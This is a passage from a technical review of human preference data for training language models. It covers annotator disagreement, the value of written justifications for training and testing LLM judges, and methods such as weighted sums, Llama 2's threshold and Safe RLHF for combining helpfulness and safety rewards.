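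Published agreement figures for individual criteria are rarer than overall ones. The majority rates for REPA, the Russian collection, are not corrected for chance. Ties probably inflate the harmfulness rate most, as they would in PRIMEAPE.

### What divides the annotators

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, groups its sources into the data, the task and the annotators. It also reports that researchers used to remove disagreement as noise but increasingly model it as information about people's perspectives. Zhang and colleagues take this second view. They examined 100 divided pairs from each of the two collections and drew up ten causes, which appear below with the criterion in the five-criterion scheme that each would most likely affect:

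| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Nearest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% | Relevance |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% | Overall quality |
| An instruction with several valid readings | 20% | 22% | Relevance |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% | Safety |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Safety |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% | Overall quality |
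| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Truthfulness |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% | Relevance |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% | Safety |
| Refusal because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% | Relevance |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. Length was the most common cause in both collections. In one MultiPref pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response had 356 words and the other 53, and which is better depends on how much the reader wants to know. The same is true of the Canberra pair. Disagreements about refusals were common in MultiPref, which includes instructions meant to provoke harmful replies. PRIMEAPE excludes refusals, so it probably understates how much people disagree about safety.

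Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The table only partly supports this. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses, and a large difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement. Three of the researchers independently classified further pairs and agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Their list of causes also omits inattention, which can't be detected from the responses.

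Jha's data provide some independent support. The experts' and crowd workers' majority labels differed on about half the pairs, whether the two models were closely matched or far apart. If people disagreed only because many responses were hard to tell apart, they should have disagreed less when one model was much better than the other. This evidence is indirect, since a strong model can still give a poor answer.

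If many disagreements reflect real differences in preference, they are worth keeping in the data. Four ties and a two-two split have the same average, but four ties suggest that nobody minds which response a user gets, while a split may mean that each response is strongly disliked by two people. In 11% of MultiPref pairs, annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement between annotators as a sign of how strongly people prefer a response, which works for close pairs but treats strong opposing preferences as weak ones.

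Standard reward models do not identify the pairs on which people have strong opposing preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref's majority labels and checked whether small differences between its scores picked out these pairs. It scored 0.458 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then trained a model that gives each response a range of likely scores instead of a single number, with a wider range where people differ more. This model scored 0.615 and predicted which response people preferred just as well as the standard one (66.4% against 66.3%). The text of a response therefore contains some weak clues that people will disagree about it.

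### Telling mistakes from opinions

The best evidence that not all disagreement is a difference of opinion comes from people whose own judgements conflict. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students judged 720 response pairs from Anthropic's data in two ways. They scored each response from 1 to 5 and, at a separate time, saw both responses together, chose one or neither, and said how much better their choice was. Two students judged each pair, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

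Comparing the responses directly did not make the students more consistent. Kappa was 0.48 for the marks and 0.43 for comparisons that included strength of preference. When the researchers converted the marks into a choice of A, B or neither, the two formats were nearly equal, at 0.38 and 0.40. These results weaken the usual case for comparisons, but they don't overturn Li and colleagues' finding that comparisons separated similar chatbots with less effort.

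The students also disagreed on different pairs depending on the format. The overlap between the two formats' most disputed pairs was only 0.25, where 1 would mean that the pairs were the same. Few pairs were ambiguous in themselves, and much of the disagreement depended on how the researchers asked for judgments.

The choices can be broken down further:

| Who is compared | Same choice | One chose a winner, the other choice was neither | Opposite winners |
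|---|---|---|---|
| Two students, comparing directly | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Two students, choices taken from their marks | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| One student, comparison against own marks | 60% | 28% | 12% |

One student reversed their own choice in 12% of cases, slightly less often than two different students made opposite choices (14% to 19%). Much of the disagreement between people may therefore come from each person's own inconsistency. The change of format could have caused some of the reversals, so asking the same person the same question twice would be a cleaner test. Prolific plans such a study for HUMAINE.

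In every row, annotators disagreed more often about whether to choose a winner than about which response was better. The same was true of Jha's unanimous groups, and HUMAINE's participants differed most in how readily they chose a winner. A clear rule for ties would therefore be an easy improvement. Annotators could, for instance, choose a winner only when they can name a difference that the user would notice. The rule should remove some disagreement unrelated to response quality, and it might have brought the French and Spanish naturalness labels closer together.

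The remaining disagreements need different treatment on each criterion. On truthfulness, two annotators who disagree can exchange sources. If one then changes their label, as the annotator in the Canberra pair presumably would have, the original label was a mistake and the researchers should correct it. If both accept the facts but differ over how serious an error is, the guidelines need a rule for judging severity. Disagreements about relevance often come from an unclear instruction, which the researchers can rewrite or discard.

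When annotators disagree on naturalness or overall quality, there may be no error to correct, and a majority vote would discard a view that many users share. The same applies to safety when annotators agree on what could happen but not on how much risk is acceptable. In these cases, researchers should keep every annotator's verdict. Jha looked at two other collections that could not be used to study disagreement, because one had a single participant per conversation and the other was released with only averaged scores.

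## What the written justifications are for

In the five-criterion scheme, the annotator writes a short justification for every verdict, including ties. Without these explanations, two annotators who disagree could not settle the matter by exchanging sources, or discover that they weigh an error differently. Researchers use the justifications to check the labels, train models and test whether an LLM judge notices the same faults as a person. The evidence for these uses ranges from good to almost none.

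### What annotators write

PRIMEAPE contains 11,025 justifications with an average of 29.5 words each, or about 325,000 words in total. The length depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Average words |
|---|---|
| Relevance | 35.5 |
| Overall quality | 33.7 |
| Naturalness | 29.2 |
| Truthfulness | 28.2 |
| Safety | 20.8 |

The safety texts are probably the shortest because most of them explain a tie, and there is little to write when neither response is harmful.

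A longer justification isn't necessarily a better one. Suppose a user asks for 30 degrees Celsius in Fahrenheit. Both responses give the right formula, but A arrives at 86 and B at 84. Two annotators prefer A on truthfulness and explain why:

- "Response A is more truthful because it provides accurate information. Response B is less accurate, so A is the better choice."
- "Both responses use the right formula, but B gets the sum wrong at the end. 30 × 1.8 + 32 is 86, not 84."

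The first annotator wrote the required two sentences, but they only repeat the verdict and would fit any pair. The second names the deciding difference and where it occurs, so a reviewer can check it in seconds. The second annotator also keeps to the criterion, since a remark that B sounds stiff would belong under naturalness.

Annotators don't always keep the criteria separate. In the Canberra pair from ELOQUENT Lab, the annotator called the longer response less natural because it had details the user hadn't asked for, which is a point about relevance. When a justification gives a reason that belongs to another criterion, the verdict may be based on that criterion too.

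A tie has no deciding difference, so the annotator should record what they checked, for example "both dates are right" or "the poem makes no factual claims".

### Catching mistaken verdicts

The simplest mistake a reviewer can catch is a slip, where the annotator argues for A but clicks B. Slips seem to be rare in the released data. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read 75 human justifications in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the instruction or the responses, and decide which verdict each one supported. They named the recorded verdict in all but one case (99%). Reviewers had already checked these texts, so the test doesn't measure how many slips annotators originally made.

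Factual mistakes are harder to catch, especially when the annotator cites no source, as in the Canberra pair.

Reviewers also let some empty justifications through, although the guidelines prohibit vague reasons. In the Yoruba data, where annotators reviewed each other's work, 13 justifications include the claim that "Response B is the best in every respect".

### Whether people judge better when they have to explain

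A more ambitious claim is that writing a justification improves the verdict. An annotator who can't think of anything to write may go back and read the responses again. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, agree that requiring reasons "encourages more careful evaluation of the context and trade-offs". They cite earlier work on reward-model data but do not test the claim.

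The two largest sources of human justifications can't be used to test it either, because all their annotators had to write them. Both come from the chip company NVIDIA. The smaller one, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), had three to five people label each pair. Annotators first marked both responses on five qualities, then chose the better response, said how much better it was and explained their choice. They couldn't choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences.

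Even though the annotators explained their choices, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.489. They might have agreed even less without the explanations. Kappa rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept only the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the tenth of pairs on which even those three were far apart.

The larger collection has 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators, who wrote 10 to 50 words justifying each choice. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* a kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering. They attribute this agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering, and don't mention the justifications as a cause.

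A proper test would randomly assign annotators to write reasons or not, give both groups pairs with planted errors, and count how many errors each group catches. It should also check for harm, because annotators who write reasons may favour qualities that are easy to put into words. For example, it is easier to write that a response has a numbered list than to explain why it is charming.

### Explaining a disagreement

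Written justifications can show whether two annotators disagree about a fact or want different things from a response, which their labels alone can't. Suppose two annotators compare responses to a question about baking bread. One prefers A because it also gives the temperature for a fan oven. The other prefers B because A puts the temperature below three paragraphs of history. These annotators want different things from the response. If the second had written that A's temperature was wrong, the two could have looked it up.

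Justifications can also show that annotators reached the same verdict for different reasons. In one NVIDIA pair, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. One response suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized", and explains the difference between a metaphor and a literal claim. Three annotators criticised this response. One found the lesson on metaphors irrelevant and the quotation unsupported, another objected only to the quotation, and the third said that the response hadn't corrected the name.

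The third annotator was wrong, since the response does correct the name to Howe. According to one comment in the feedback, Hurd's first name was Douglas. Douglas Hurd was one of Thatcher's ministers, and neither response mentioned him.

Researchers have so far made little use of justifications for studying disagreement. Zhang and colleagues inferred the ten causes described in the previous section from the responses. NVIDIA's filtering removes the most disputed pairs, where several people's reasons would be most informative. A researcher could start with the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference whose labels average out to a tie, because the release still includes the justifications for those pairs.

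### Training a model on the text

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model learns to judge better from justifications than from verdicts alone. They had given annotators little guidance on how to write the justifications, so they had to clean the texts first. They dropped the 7.6% in which the annotator didn't state which response was better. Some of these listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing the responses, and others called the responses equal although the form had no such option. The researchers didn't have an LLM rewrite them because they feared that it would invent content. They kept 24,698 justifications of about 100 words each.

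They then trained the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 to compare two responses. One version learned to write a human-style explanation before naming the winner, and another learned only to name the winner. The researchers tested both on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons where one response counts as correct:

| Training | Overall | Difficult chat pairs | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
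| None | 84.0% | 70.2% | 86.0% |
| Verdicts only | 90.0% | 80.0% | 90.9% |
| Verdicts with justifications | 88.1% | 82.2% | 84.9% |

Adding justifications lowered the overall score by almost two points. They may have helped slightly on difficult chat pairs, which are closest to the training data and require the model to tell a very good answer from a good one. On maths and code, the model trained with justifications did worse than the untrained one, perhaps because comments about clarity and completeness do little to teach a model to find bugs.

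Using up to three people's justifications for each pair, instead of one, raised the overall score from 86.1% to 88.1%, mostly because of better results on the difficult chat pairs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model works out why a response is better more effectively on its own than by copying human explanations. They add that their data were limited and loosely written, and that more structured justifications might give a different result.

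Standard reward models, which produce only a score, did better than all of these, with up to 94.1%. Another advantage of a model that writes reasons is that the person making the final decision can read them.

### From free text to a checklist

To use human reasons as a reference for an LLM judge, researchers need a way to compare the judge's explanation with the annotator's. Comparing the wording doesn't work well, because people can express the same criticism in many ways. The ELOQUENT competition used three measures: shared word sequences, similarity of meaning as computed by a language model, and a score from an LLM judge. Butenko reports that one small model's explanations scored 8.4, 83.1 and 24.3 respectively. The three scales aren't comparable, and none of the scores shows whether the model found the same fault as the annotator.

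In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Binghai Wang and his colleagues at Alibaba and two Chinese universities replaced free text with checklists. They took 1,000 pairs from the larger NVIDIA collection and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into separate points, keeping specific faults that the comments could support, merging repetitions and dropping general praise. Each pair has three to seven points, 4.4 on average. The researchers checked 93 of the lists by hand and named the dataset HelpSteer3-Atomic.

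One user in this set asks for advertisements for something called "Tips", about playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100 characters. The human checklist has four points:

- Response A never mentions the name "Tips".
- Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
- Response A goes over 100 characters if the hashtags count.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

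The last point counts against B, which the annotators still preferred.

Wang and colleagues then asked an LLM judge for a verdict and its five most important reasons. A second model, in a procedure they call MetaJudge, compares these with the human checklist and gives each human point a score between 0 (missing or too vague) and 1 (fully matched). Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so a broad complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" can't earn credit several times. The result for a pair is:

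consistency = sum of the match scores / number of human points

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B in the advertisement pair, and only their justifications show that o3 judged it better. o3 found the missing name, the excess length and the missing idea, matching three of the four points for a consistency of 75%. o3-mini matched none of them. It praised B for its emojis and for labelling its own advertisements "Under 100 Characters", a label it accepted as true.

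Across the whole set, the two models' verdicts were also about equally accurate, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of 19 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged only about 40%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the best score may now be higher.

The 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would score. If a second group of annotators wrote five reasons for each pair, they would surely miss some of the first group's points and raise valid ones of their own. Their score would be a fairer target than 100%. The formula also doesn't deduct points for false criticisms, so a judge that gives three correct reasons and two false ones gets the same score as one that gives three correct reasons and two harmless ones.

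The checklists also lose information. In the Thatcher example, GPT-5 discarded the comment about Douglas Hurd as irrelevant because it wasn't a criticism of either response, so a judge that identified whom the user meant would get no credit for it.

The measurement is fairly stable. Two different models gave nearly identical scores when used for the matching. The ranking of the judges was also similar on 207 creative-writing pairs labelled by other annotators, with a correlation of 0.85. However, the researchers had removed about 40% of the original 350 samples from that set because the annotators disagreed, so it covers the easier cases.

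### Rewarding a judge for finding the same faults

With the checklists, Wang and colleagues could also train judges on human reasons without making them imitate human sentences. They converted the reasons in the NVIDIA data into checklists and trained two models by reinforcement learning. For each attempt, the model received this reward:

reward = reason score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 if the model picks the same response as the annotators and 0 if it doesn't. The reason score is higher when the model's reasons match the human points and the matches come early in its list. The two scores are multiplied, so the result is zero if the verdict is wrong or the reasons are irrelevant. Both parts proved necessary. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model started giving verdicts that contradicted them.

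For comparison, they trained the same models with the verdict score alone and changed nothing else. They tested all four on two sets of difficult comparisons:

| Model | Test | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
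| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

This is the best evidence that human justifications can improve a trained judge. It is compatible with the earlier result from HelpSteer2-Preference, where the model had to reproduce what an annotator had written, including the filler and the matters of taste. In the later project, the model had to find the same faults as the annotator but could describe them in any wording. That project also had more data, cleaner reasons and different models, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

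Training on verdicts alone made the judges' reasons worse. The share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, as if the judges picked a winner first and justified the choice afterwards. Training on both verdicts and reasons almost eliminated such one-sided reasons. Consistency with the human checklists fell from 25% to 21% after training on verdicts alone, but rose to 37% after training on both.

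However, the improvement in reasoning hardly carried over to a new kind of text. On the creative-writing pairs, consistency was 23.9% before training and 25.3% after training with reasons. Training with verdicts alone lowered it to 16.8%, so the main benefit of including reasons was avoiding that drop.

The researchers also used the larger judges to train an assistant. On a creative-writing test, the assistant scored 69.1% when trained with the judge that had learned from reasons and 62.0% when trained with the other. On difficult general requests, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

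### Reading the verdict back from the text

A good justification should at least make the verdict clear. Mikhailov and colleagues tested this with a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another. They gave it each human justification and three statements: that response A is better, that response B is better, and that they are equally good. They counted the statement with the highest probability as the verdict.

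The model recovered the annotator's verdict in 81% to 88% of cases in six of the seven languages. Always answering "tie" would have been right for about 59% of the English labels, so the model clearly used information from the text. In Yoruba, it recovered the verdict in only 56% of cases.

The failures in Yoruba are mostly due to the model. It chose A as the better response for all 13 justifications that called B the best in every respect, and for all 57 that said neither response contained anything harmful. These justifications may be uninformative, but their meaning is clear. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore left Yoruba out of their automatic comparisons of reasons. The model was also less reliable than people in English, Norwegian and Urdu, with an accuracy of 81% to 87%, compared with 99% for the human readers on their smaller sample.

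Using the model to find slips automatically would flag about 810 of the 6,210 English justifications, the ones where its answer differs from the label. If the human readers' one miss in 75 is typical, at most about 80 of those would be real slips, so a reviewer would have to read about ten flagged texts to find one.

Checking whether the verdict can be recovered from a justification is also a weak test of the justification's quality. "Response A is more truthful because it provides accurate information" passes because its first five words state the verdict. The mistaken Canberra justification would pass too, since it makes clear which response the annotator preferred.

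### Whether the stated reason decided the verdict

A clear and accurate justification may still not be the reason for the choice. In PRIMEAPE's interface, the buttons come before the text box, so an annotator can pick a response on a general impression and then, in good faith, look for a good reason to write down.

Wang and colleagues had an LLM classify what annotators discussed in the HelpSteer2-Preference justifications. About 77% of the justifications dealt with helpfulness and 61% with correctness. Only 0.3% mentioned how authoritative a response sounded, and another 0.3% whether it agreed with views the user had stated. The researchers conclude that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance.

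If few justifications mention tone, it may have had little influence, or it may have influenced annotators without their noticing. The crowd workers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues overlooked errors in confidently worded responses. If they had written justifications, they would presumably have praised those responses for accuracy, not confidence. Few people would write that they chose a response because it agreed with the user, either. Counting the stated reasons shows which ones annotators consider acceptable, but it can't rule out others.

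One reply is that most uses of a justification don't depend on whether it gives the real cause of the verdict. If a response says that 30 degrees Celsius is 84 Fahrenheit, the conversion is wrong whether or not it swayed the annotator. A reviewer can verify the error, and a judge that finds it has found a real fault. Looking for a reason can also overturn an annotator's first impression, provided the annotator is willing to change the verdict.

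Researchers can also test the cause directly by removing the fault and asking annotators to judge the pair again. If they still called the longer Canberra response less truthful once the date was deleted, the date was not the reason for their verdict. This test would need many pairs and several annotators, because annotators sometimes reverse their own choices even when the responses stay the same, as the students did in the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev.

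The objection is strongest when the justifications become training data. A judge rewarded for matching human reasons will learn to give the reasons people give. If people say "accurate" when they mean "confident", the judge can learn to choose the confident response and call it accurate, and both parts of its reward will go up.

### Whether the writing is worth the time

The five justifications for each pair total about 148 words. If annotators compose and type about 30 words a minute, which is a guess, the writing takes about five of the average 12 minutes spent on a pair. Without the justifications, two people could each label the pair in a total of about 14 minutes. PRIMEAPE has only one annotator per pair, so this is a serious alternative that would let it measure inter-annotator agreement.

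Some of the written explanations also add very little information. Explanations of safety ties make up about 13% of all the words in PRIMEAPE, and most of them presumably repeat that neither response is harmful. Six of the eleven annotators who answered the survey found the task repetitive. But if ties needed no explanation, a tired annotator could save time by marking more pairs as ties. A team could instead offer a short menu of reasons for ties, such as "both correct", "both wrong" and "nothing to check", and ask for a full explanation on a random sample.

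The value of a written justification for the choice of winner depends on how the team plans to use it. A standard reward model uses only the verdict, so a team that only wants to train one would probably do better to spend the time on more pairs or a second opinion. A team that is training or testing a judge that explains itself needs the reasons, and should ask annotators for separate, specific points from the start so that it doesn't have to rely on another model to extract them later.

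## Combining the criteria into a training signal

Training needs one number per response, so a team that has labelled each criterion separately must combine the results. It can combine the labels before training, or train one reward model per criterion and combine the scores. Either way, someone has to decide how to weigh safety against usefulness, and different methods can lead to different preferred responses from the same labels.

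Suppose a user asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles. Response A is "Wipe the tiles with soapy water and open a window." Response B is "Spray on diluted bleach, leave it for ten minutes, then scrub and rinse." B works better, but it doesn't mention gloves or fresh air, and bleach can irritate the skin and lungs. Two reward models, one fitted to verdicts on helpfulness and the other to verdicts on safety, give these scores from 0 to 1:

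| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Helpfulness stands in here for every quality except safety, which keeps the sums short.

### The overall verdict and the weighted sum

The simplest method fits a reward model to the overall-quality labels and ignores the specific criteria. If the annotator thinks B's better cleaning method is worth the small risk, the label favours B. Nobody has to choose weights in advance, because the annotator decides how much each criterion matters in each pair, but the label doesn't record that decision.

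A weighted sum makes the trade-off explicit:

score = w × safety + (1 − w) × helpfulness

With equal weights (w = 0.5), A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.75, so B wins. With w = 0.8, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.72, so A wins. The winner changes at w = 2/3.

The weights are hard to interpret because the two reward models may spread their scores differently. Researchers often standardise the scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. This can change which response wins, even when the weights stay the same. Suppose helpfulness averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and safety averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Response A has standardised scores of −1 on helpfulness and +1 on safety, and response B has +1 on helpfulness and −1 on safety. With a weight of w = 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on helpfulness, the original scores favour B (0.74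 to 0.70), but the standardised scores favour A (0.2 to −0.2).

In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this method to train models that read images as well as text. They collected nine responses to each of 53,101 instructions. A large model, Qwen3.5-397B, compared pairs of responses on harmlessness and on helpfulness, with each pair presented in both orders. The researchers trained one reward model on the harmlessness verdicts and another on the helpfulness verdicts. They then standardised the two reward models' scores and combined them, giving harmlessness a weight of 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the model they were training. For each instruction, they labelled the response with the highest combined score as preferred and a random other response as rejected.

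A weight of 0.8 means that one standard deviation of harmlessness counts as much as four of helpfulness, and at 0.9 as much as nine. That may be reasonable for a dataset in which just over half the instructions are unsafe, but it would not suit a choice between two cake recipes. Wu and colleagues sensibly picked the weight by testing on held-out data, though the result depends on how the test scores responses. Their models were safer on average than models trained on four other datasets. This doesn't show that the weight was right, because the training also used pairs of images where the same question is safe with one image and unsafe with the other.

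### Safety first

Ranking the criteria in a strict order removes the need for weights. If safety comes first, the safer response wins, and helpfulness matters only when the two are equally safe. In the mould pair, A wins on safety, 0.9 to 0.7, and would win however unhelpful it was.

The rule works poorly on a reward model's scores because two scores are almost never exactly equal, so helpfulness would almost never matter. It works better on human verdicts, because annotators can call a tie when they consider a difference in safety too small to matter. In PRIMEAPE, safety would decide only 5.4% of pairs, and the other criteria would decide the rest.

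Meta's researchers applied part of this rule when they prepared the data for the *Llama 2* (2023) chat models. Their annotators compared pairs for safety and also recorded which responses were safe. Of the pairs the researchers kept, both responses were safe in 47%, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. They left out every pair in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they believed people would prefer the safer response. This may have removed some mistakes, but it also removed any pair in which an annotator had thought the risk worth taking, so a reward model trained on the remaining pairs can't learn when people make that choice.

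### A threshold, as in Llama 2

For Llama 2, Meta's researchers trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, partly because the two qualities sometimes conflict. They merged the scores with a threshold:

score = safety score, if the instruction is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

score = helpfulness score, otherwise

The tag marks instructions that might draw an unsafe response. A question about mould probably wouldn't have one. Both responses also score well above 0.15 for safety, so only helpfulness counts, and B wins by 0.8 to 0.4. If the instruction were tagged, A would win on safety.

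A threshold suits the common case in which both responses are safe enough and the user wants the better one, but it depends on the safety model's accuracy. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but these made up only 55% of all unsafe responses. The other 45% passed the threshold, and on an untagged instruction the training would reward them only for helpfulness.

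The formula also compares safety scores with helpfulness scores as if they were on the same scale, which can produce odd rankings. On an untagged instruction, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 outranks a perfectly safe but unhelpful one with a helpfulness score of 0.05, because the formula uses both scores unchanged.

The evidence for using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety is mixed. On pairs compared for helpfulness, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On pairs compared for safety, the safety model agreed with them 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model nearly as often, at 62.8%. The helpfulness model had also trained on some safety data, so this result is consistent with Anthropic's earlier finding that one model can learn both qualities from a mixture.

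### A limit on average harm, as in Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set a limit on harm and trained the model to be as helpful as possible within it. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a later paper on the same method, d is the limit:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average harm ≤ d

If harm is 1 minus the safety score, A's harm is 0.1 and B's is 0.3. Suppose d is 0.2. If the mould question were the only instruction, the model could give B half the time and A the other half, for an average harm of exactly 0.2. In practice, the average covers thousands of instructions, so the model can give B every time if its responses to the others are very safe.

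The constraint therefore doesn't pick a winner from a pair directly. Training enforces it with an adjustable penalty, λ (lambda):

score = helpfulness − λ × harm

A scores 0.4 − 0.1λ and B scores 0.8 − 0.3λ, so B wins when λ is below 2 and A wins when it is above 2. For any fixed λ, this is a weighted sum, and λ = 2 corresponds to the weight of 2/3 where the winner changed before. The team chooses a limit on average harm instead of choosing the weight directly, and training raises λ when average harm is above the limit and lowers it when average harm is below.

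#### Labelling the two qualities

Dai and colleagues had people label the data in two stages. Annotators first checked each response against 14 kinds of harm, including violence, fraud and self-harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked two responses to the same instruction, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators found this artificial separation hard to grasp at first, so the researchers wrote two guides with examples and explanations. Of about 200 candidate annotators, 70 passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers.

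The first stage is essential to the method, because a limit needs a fixed zero and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores. Dai and colleagues created a zero by treating each safe-or-unsafe label as a comparison with an imaginary response exactly on the border, which has a harm score of 0. The harm model then learns from both kinds of label, and a score C corresponds to this probability:

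P(annotators call the response harmful) = σ(C)

Under the logistic function, a score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, and a score of −3 to 5%. PRIMEAPE's safety labels couldn't fix the zero point of this scale because they merge the two kinds of tie, but the older separate options, "both good" and "both bad", would help.

Annotators who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when the same responses were labelled only for overall preference. In the researchers' checks, annotators were at least 90% accurate with separate labels and less than 80% accurate with a single label. These results support asking separate questions, although the agreement figures aren't corrected for chance and the annotation guides may account for part of the improvement.

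#### What the experiments found

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave harmful answers, and trained it in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model to find instructions that still led to harmful responses, and added these instructions to the data. The limit on the average harm score was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

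Human annotators found that harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on a test set made up largely of risky instructions. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to beating the original model about 89% and 80% of the time. The drop in harmful responses therefore didn't come simply from refusing to help.

The researchers also trained a model on the overall preferences alone. It became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels and a limit. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports the same advantage on a larger range of safety data, but it builds on the same Peking University project, so an independent test would be more convincing. The helpfulness scores alone wouldn't have been enough to prevent harm, because in *BeaverTails* (2023), which supplied the labelling method, they didn't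 correlate significantly with whether annotators called a response safe.

Fixed weights also did worse than the adjustable penalty. Dai and colleagues tried seven, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones (1 and 2) improved both, but by less than the adjustable penalty. GPT-4 judged this comparison. The researchers didn't try weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight might have narrowed the gap.

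The main weakness of Safe RLHF is that it limits only the average harm score, so individual responses can still be harmful. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to be harmless, but settled for the average because the stricter condition is hard to enforce in training. Nine responses with a harm score of −4 and one with +6 average −3, so they meet the limit, even though the last response is almost certainly harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit.

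*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods intended to fix this. One adds a high-confidence guarantee, and the other constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model generates a response.

### One pair, two possible winners

These are the results for the mould pair:

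| Method | Setting | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | The annotator accepts the risk | B |
| Weighted sum | Safety weight 0.5 | B |
| Weighted sum | Safety weight 0.8 | A |
| Strict order | Safety first | A |
| Threshold | Ordinary instruction | B |
| Threshold | Instruction tagged as risky | A |
| Limit on average harm | λ below 2 | B |
| Limit on average harm | λ above 2 | A |

The weights, thresholds and limits used to combine the criteria affect what the model learns as much as the choice of method does. A team that publishes its labels without these settings leaves out part of what it taught the model.

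For most everyday requests, a threshold or a limit seems better than a fixed weight, because once both responses are safe enough, few users would give up a better answer for a slightly safer one. But both methods need labels that mark each response as acceptable or not, and someone still has to decide what counts as safe enough.

### When a majority of criteria goes round in a circle

A team might try to avoid choosing weights by preferring the response that is better on more criteria. In the mould pair, A is safer and B is more helpful, so the result is a tie. With three responses, the result can be worse, because the preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

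Suppose three responses explain why there are tides. A covers the question best and reads fairly well but makes a serious mistake. B is entirely accurate but less complete, and stiffly written. C reads best but leaves out the most and contains a small slip. Ranked on three criteria, they come out as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A | B | C |
| Truthfulness | B | C | A |
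| Naturalness | C | A | B |

Taking a majority vote across criteria can produce a cycle, in which response A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. This happens with three criteria if A beats B only on relevance and naturalness, B beats C only on relevance and truthfulness, and C beats A only on truthfulness and naturalness. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections in the eighteenth century.

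No set of scores can reproduce this result, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. A reward model fitted to these three labels alone would do best by giving all three responses the same score and predicting 50% for every pair, so it would learn no preference from the annotator's nine judgements.

A weighted sum can't produce cyclic preferences, because it gives each response a single score. A safety-first rule can produce them if it ignores small differences in safety. For example, if we add a third response to the mould pair, with a safety score of 0.5 and a helpfulness score of 0.9, and ignore safety gaps below 0.25, the preferences form a cycle. B beats A on helpfulness, the new response beats B on helpfulness, and A beats the new response on safety.

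PRIMEAPE has up to ten pairs for each instruction, which form up to ten sets of three responses. Before training on a majority vote across criteria like these, developers could count the cycles in the public data, where response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### What the overall verdict adds

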